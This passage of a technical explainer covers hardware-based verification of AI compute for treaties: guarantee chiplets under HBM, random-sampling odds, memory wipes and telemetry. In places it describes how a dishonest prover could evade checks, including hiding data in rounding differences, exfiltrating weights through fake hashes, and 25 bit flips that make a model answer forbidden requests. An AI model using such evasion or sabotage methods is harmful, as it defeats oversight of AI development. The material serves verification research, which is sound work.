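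*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one way to tie the record to the memory. When loading a workload, the prover declares whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights, training data and user data. Trusted system software checks the declaration, and a hardware-backed certificate records the result. The verifier must also check that the prover hasn't hidden or deleted any certificates. The chips would need somewhere safe to keep such records when the power is off, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests flash memory in a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply.

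Inspection also poses a risk to an honest prover. The treaty requires the prover to install a device that can inspect its memory, and such a device can read the weights. The verifier may be a rival who wants those weights, so the prover has reason to treat the device as a possible means of attack.

### Where to put a guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne's series proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small guarantee processor monitors an accelerator, checks locally that its work follows the agreed rules, and signs a certificate of compliance without revealing the model. A secure enclosure protects it from tampering. The rules can change if the parties named in advance approve. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), from the same series, recommends developing an open-source processor, perhaps from existing security designs such as OpenTitan or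 Caliptra.

Petrie and Aarne compare several places where the checks could run:

| Place | What the checks could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server, backed by confidential computing | Code and data loaded for the job | Probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with physical access |
| Processor already on the accelerator die | The chip's state and memory | Proprietary, so outsiders can't easily audit it |
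| Network card | Traffic between servers, and HBM through direct reads | A skilled attacker might falsify reads that pass through other components |
| Server management module | Power use, and perhaps HBM | Off the main data path, so easier to deceive |
| HBM stack | Weights and other data in the stack | Little or no programmable logic in 2025 |

HBM is an attractive place to put the checks because all leading accelerators use it and it is hard to manufacture, so a prover couldn't easily make a substitute without them. It is also the most demanding place, because an H100 moves about 3 TB/s to and from HBM, compared with 128 GB/s over PCIe. A processor handling all the memory traffic would therefore need over 20 times the throughput of one handling PCIe traffic.

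### Guaranteeable Memory

Petrie's 2025 workshop paper *Guaranteeable Memory* develops the HBM option by proposing an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small die beneath the HBM stacks that observes the memory traffic directly. The chiplet could attest to snapshots of the memory, the instructions the GPU received, or the results of random checks on the declared computations and data transfers.

For a language model, one random check might work as follows. The prover declares a model and the location of its weights. During a layer, the accelerator multiplies a matrix of weights $W$ by a list of incoming numbers $x$ and produces a list $y$. The chiplet picks a row $i$ that the prover couldn't have predicted, compares that row of weights with the declared model, and recomputes one output:

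$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

If the matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of the 67 million for the whole matrix. If the weights or the output don't match, the accelerator did something other than the declared work.

The check would run into several practical problems on a current accelerator:

- During decode, $x$ and $y$ may stay in the processor's cache and never cross the memory wires. The prover would have to write them to HBM, although they take up only kilobytes.
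- A chiplet beneath one of a Rubin GPU's eight stacks would see only about an eighth of the data, so the chiplets would have to share what they saw.
- Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The verifier has to know the order or allow a small difference, and a dishonest prover could try to hide information in that difference.

With a working chiplet beneath every stack, the verifier could establish that the declared weights were in memory at a certain time and that most of the memory traffic belonged to declared work. The chiplets couldn't account for calculations that stay on the processor die, data in the server's own memory, or accelerators that have no chiplet. If a future accelerator encrypted its HBM to protect cloud tenants, the chiplets would read only ciphertext unless they received the key.

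**Trust in the chiplet.** Petrie aims for the chiplet to provide guarantees without relying on any other part of the system, including the accelerator die. Both sides would still have to trust the company that mounted the chiplet, whoever loaded its signing key, and the factory that made it, since publishing the design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

The main objection from later work is that chips are hard to verify. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might swap a die during packaging or, without changing the circuit's layout, alter the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. *There is no need for mutually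 trusted chips* recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors that two rival states would both trust. According to the draft, three decades of work on nuclear arms control produced no mutually trusted processors beyond extremely simple chips.

Petrie and Aarne partly anticipate this objection. They suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design, or running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and taking a majority vote, though fitting three processors beneath an HBM stack would be difficult. The objection is strongest for rival states. A domestic regulator who trusts the manufacturer could reasonably accept a chiplet that a foreign government would reject.

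**The prover's weights.** The chiplet's output has to be small as well as correct. Suppose a malicious chiplet sends one 256-bit value per second that looks like a hash but really contains a piece of the model. Copying the 70 GB model from the earlier example would take

$$\frac{5.6\times10^{11}\ \text{bits}}{256\ \text{bits per second}} \approx 69\ \text{years}$$

but a thousand such chiplets, each sending a different piece, would need only 25 days. The prover therefore has to check the output. Cankaya and colleagues do this for a network device by splitting its optical signal, so that the prover receives the same hashes as the verifier and can recompute them. A chiplet's reports could pass through a similar splitter, if the prover can reproduce every bit of them.

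Nobody appears to have published a working guarantee chiplet by late 2026. Putting logic beneath the memory has become more realistic. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes custom base dies arriving with HBM4, and NVIDIA has announced one of its own. But those dies are built for speed, and a neutral chiplet would need the same companies to cooperate.

Snapshots need further work too. A Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read all its HBM, and the example model would normally produce about four tokens in that time. Unless the accelerator pauses, the snapshot mixes activations and KV cache entries from different steps, though snapshots of the weights alone don't have this problem. *Secure, Consistent, and High-Performance Memory Snapshotting*, by Cox, Yan and colleagues, reports that earlier methods either gave up consistency or slowed the machine, and it uses DRAM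 in the processor's package to avoid both.

Time may be the largest obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into accelerators would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Their target for deploying flexHEG was 2027 at the latest.

### What 3,000 random checks can find

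A verifier can't recompute everything, so most of these proposals rely on random sampling. If a fraction $f$ of the blocks is false and the verifier checks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as for test prompts. For $f = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$,

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n = 1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95.03\%$$

In blocks of 4 KB, the 70 GB model has about 17 million blocks, of which about 17,000 would be false. The verifier would need to read only 3,000 blocks, or 12 MB, to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The number of checks doesn't grow with the amount of data, so 3,000 would also be enough for a whole fleet. However, 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators is 100 accelerators, and a verifier who cares about a group that small needs more checks.

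Sampling is much less likely to find a single changed weight. The change affects one block in 17 million, so $f$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$ and 3,000 checks have only a 0.018% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check 95% of the blocks, and hashing the entire model would be simpler. The 3,000 checks would probably also miss the 25 bit flips that can make a language model answer forbidden requests, since they would find at least one of them less than 0.5% of the time. Sampling therefore suits a verifier looking for a large hidden workload but is a poor defence against sabotage.

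The formula also assumes that the prover can't predict the sample or change its answer afterwards, so the prover should commit to a hash of every block before learning which ones the verifier will check. Petrie and Aarne describe a related precaution for network traffic. Every message carries a signature, but a secret schedule determines which signatures are real. The encryption hardware runs all the time so that its activity doesn't reveal which ones they are.

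A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the example of a bit flip caused by a cosmic ray. The prover can cheat and blame a fault if the verifier accepts every such excuse, but rejecting them all will lead to false accusations that soon end the treaty. The two sides have to measure the normal rate of faults and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches beyond that rate.

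### Checking memory without a trusted chip

Researchers have made more progress with methods that can work on existing accelerators. One is to fill the memory with data the verifier can check, which leaves no room for anything hidden. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with this method on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The verifier sends a short seed, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough values to fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for values at random positions, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate any it has discarded. In the test of the server's main memory, the processor could compute 40,900 hashes within the assumed deadline of one millisecond, but recalculating a missing value required at least 65,536.

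From these measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping a tray of newer GB200 hardware would take 43 minutes, or around 24 hours if the operator also has to fill the disks. A millisecond is long enough to fetch a value from another server, which takes one or two microseconds over a fast network, so the operator has to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them. Somewhat less than 1 GB would probably remain unwiped, enough to hold about 1% of the 70 GB model. The wipe shows that almost no earlier data survived, but it doesn't restrict what the machines do next.

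*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses a similar challenge during operation. The verifier puts random data in the GPU's memory, then asks at an unpredictable time for a calculation that needs scattered pieces of it. A slow answer suggests the prover moved the data elsewhere to free up HBM.

Other proposals don't inspect the memory. Cankaya and colleagues suggest recording hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that the verifier can later demand the data behind a random sample. This doesn't stop a hidden computation, but it makes the results hard to get out if guards or cameras rule out other connections. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a current sensor that belongs to the verifier while the operator controls the GPU's software. Over five days, the method wrongly flagged 5 of 850 decode periods. When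 the reference covered all the declared workloads, they scored as high as 0.68 and other work scored as low as 0.66, so some hidden work could pass.

None of these methods can reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. They are also of little use to a tenant or a device seller, who worry about a single stolen copy. The table shows where each of the main methods is useful.

| Method | Device with a secret model | Rented accelerator | GPU shared with strangers | Company's own data centre | Treaty verification |
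|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags with freshness checks | Catch altered data, not copying | Catch altered data, if the tenant receives the error | Catch bit flips | Catch altered data, not copying | Valid for anything the prover writes |
| Error-correction counts | Little use | Useful if the tenant reads them directly | Early warning of Rowhammer | Useful, but failing parts also raise them | Little use, since the prover can edit the log |
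| Hash of the weights | Useful if the buyer can't alter the checking code | Useful if attested software computes it | Catches lasting changes to weights | Strong, since the company has the original | Shows that a declared model was present, not that it ran |
| Wire sensor or enclosure | Useful if it erases the keys by itself | Useful if the operator can't suppress the alarm | No use against another tenant | Useful if repair staff don't control it | Protects the verifier's device from the prover |
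| Attestation | Lets the seller check a device before sending a new model | Essential, but a stolen key defeats it | Doesn't reveal attacks by neighbours | Detects changed firmware | Useful only if the verifier trusts the chipmaker |
| Random sampling | Little use against copying | Likely to miss a small change | Likely to miss a few bit flips | Likely to miss sabotage of a few weights | Good at finding large-scale falsification |
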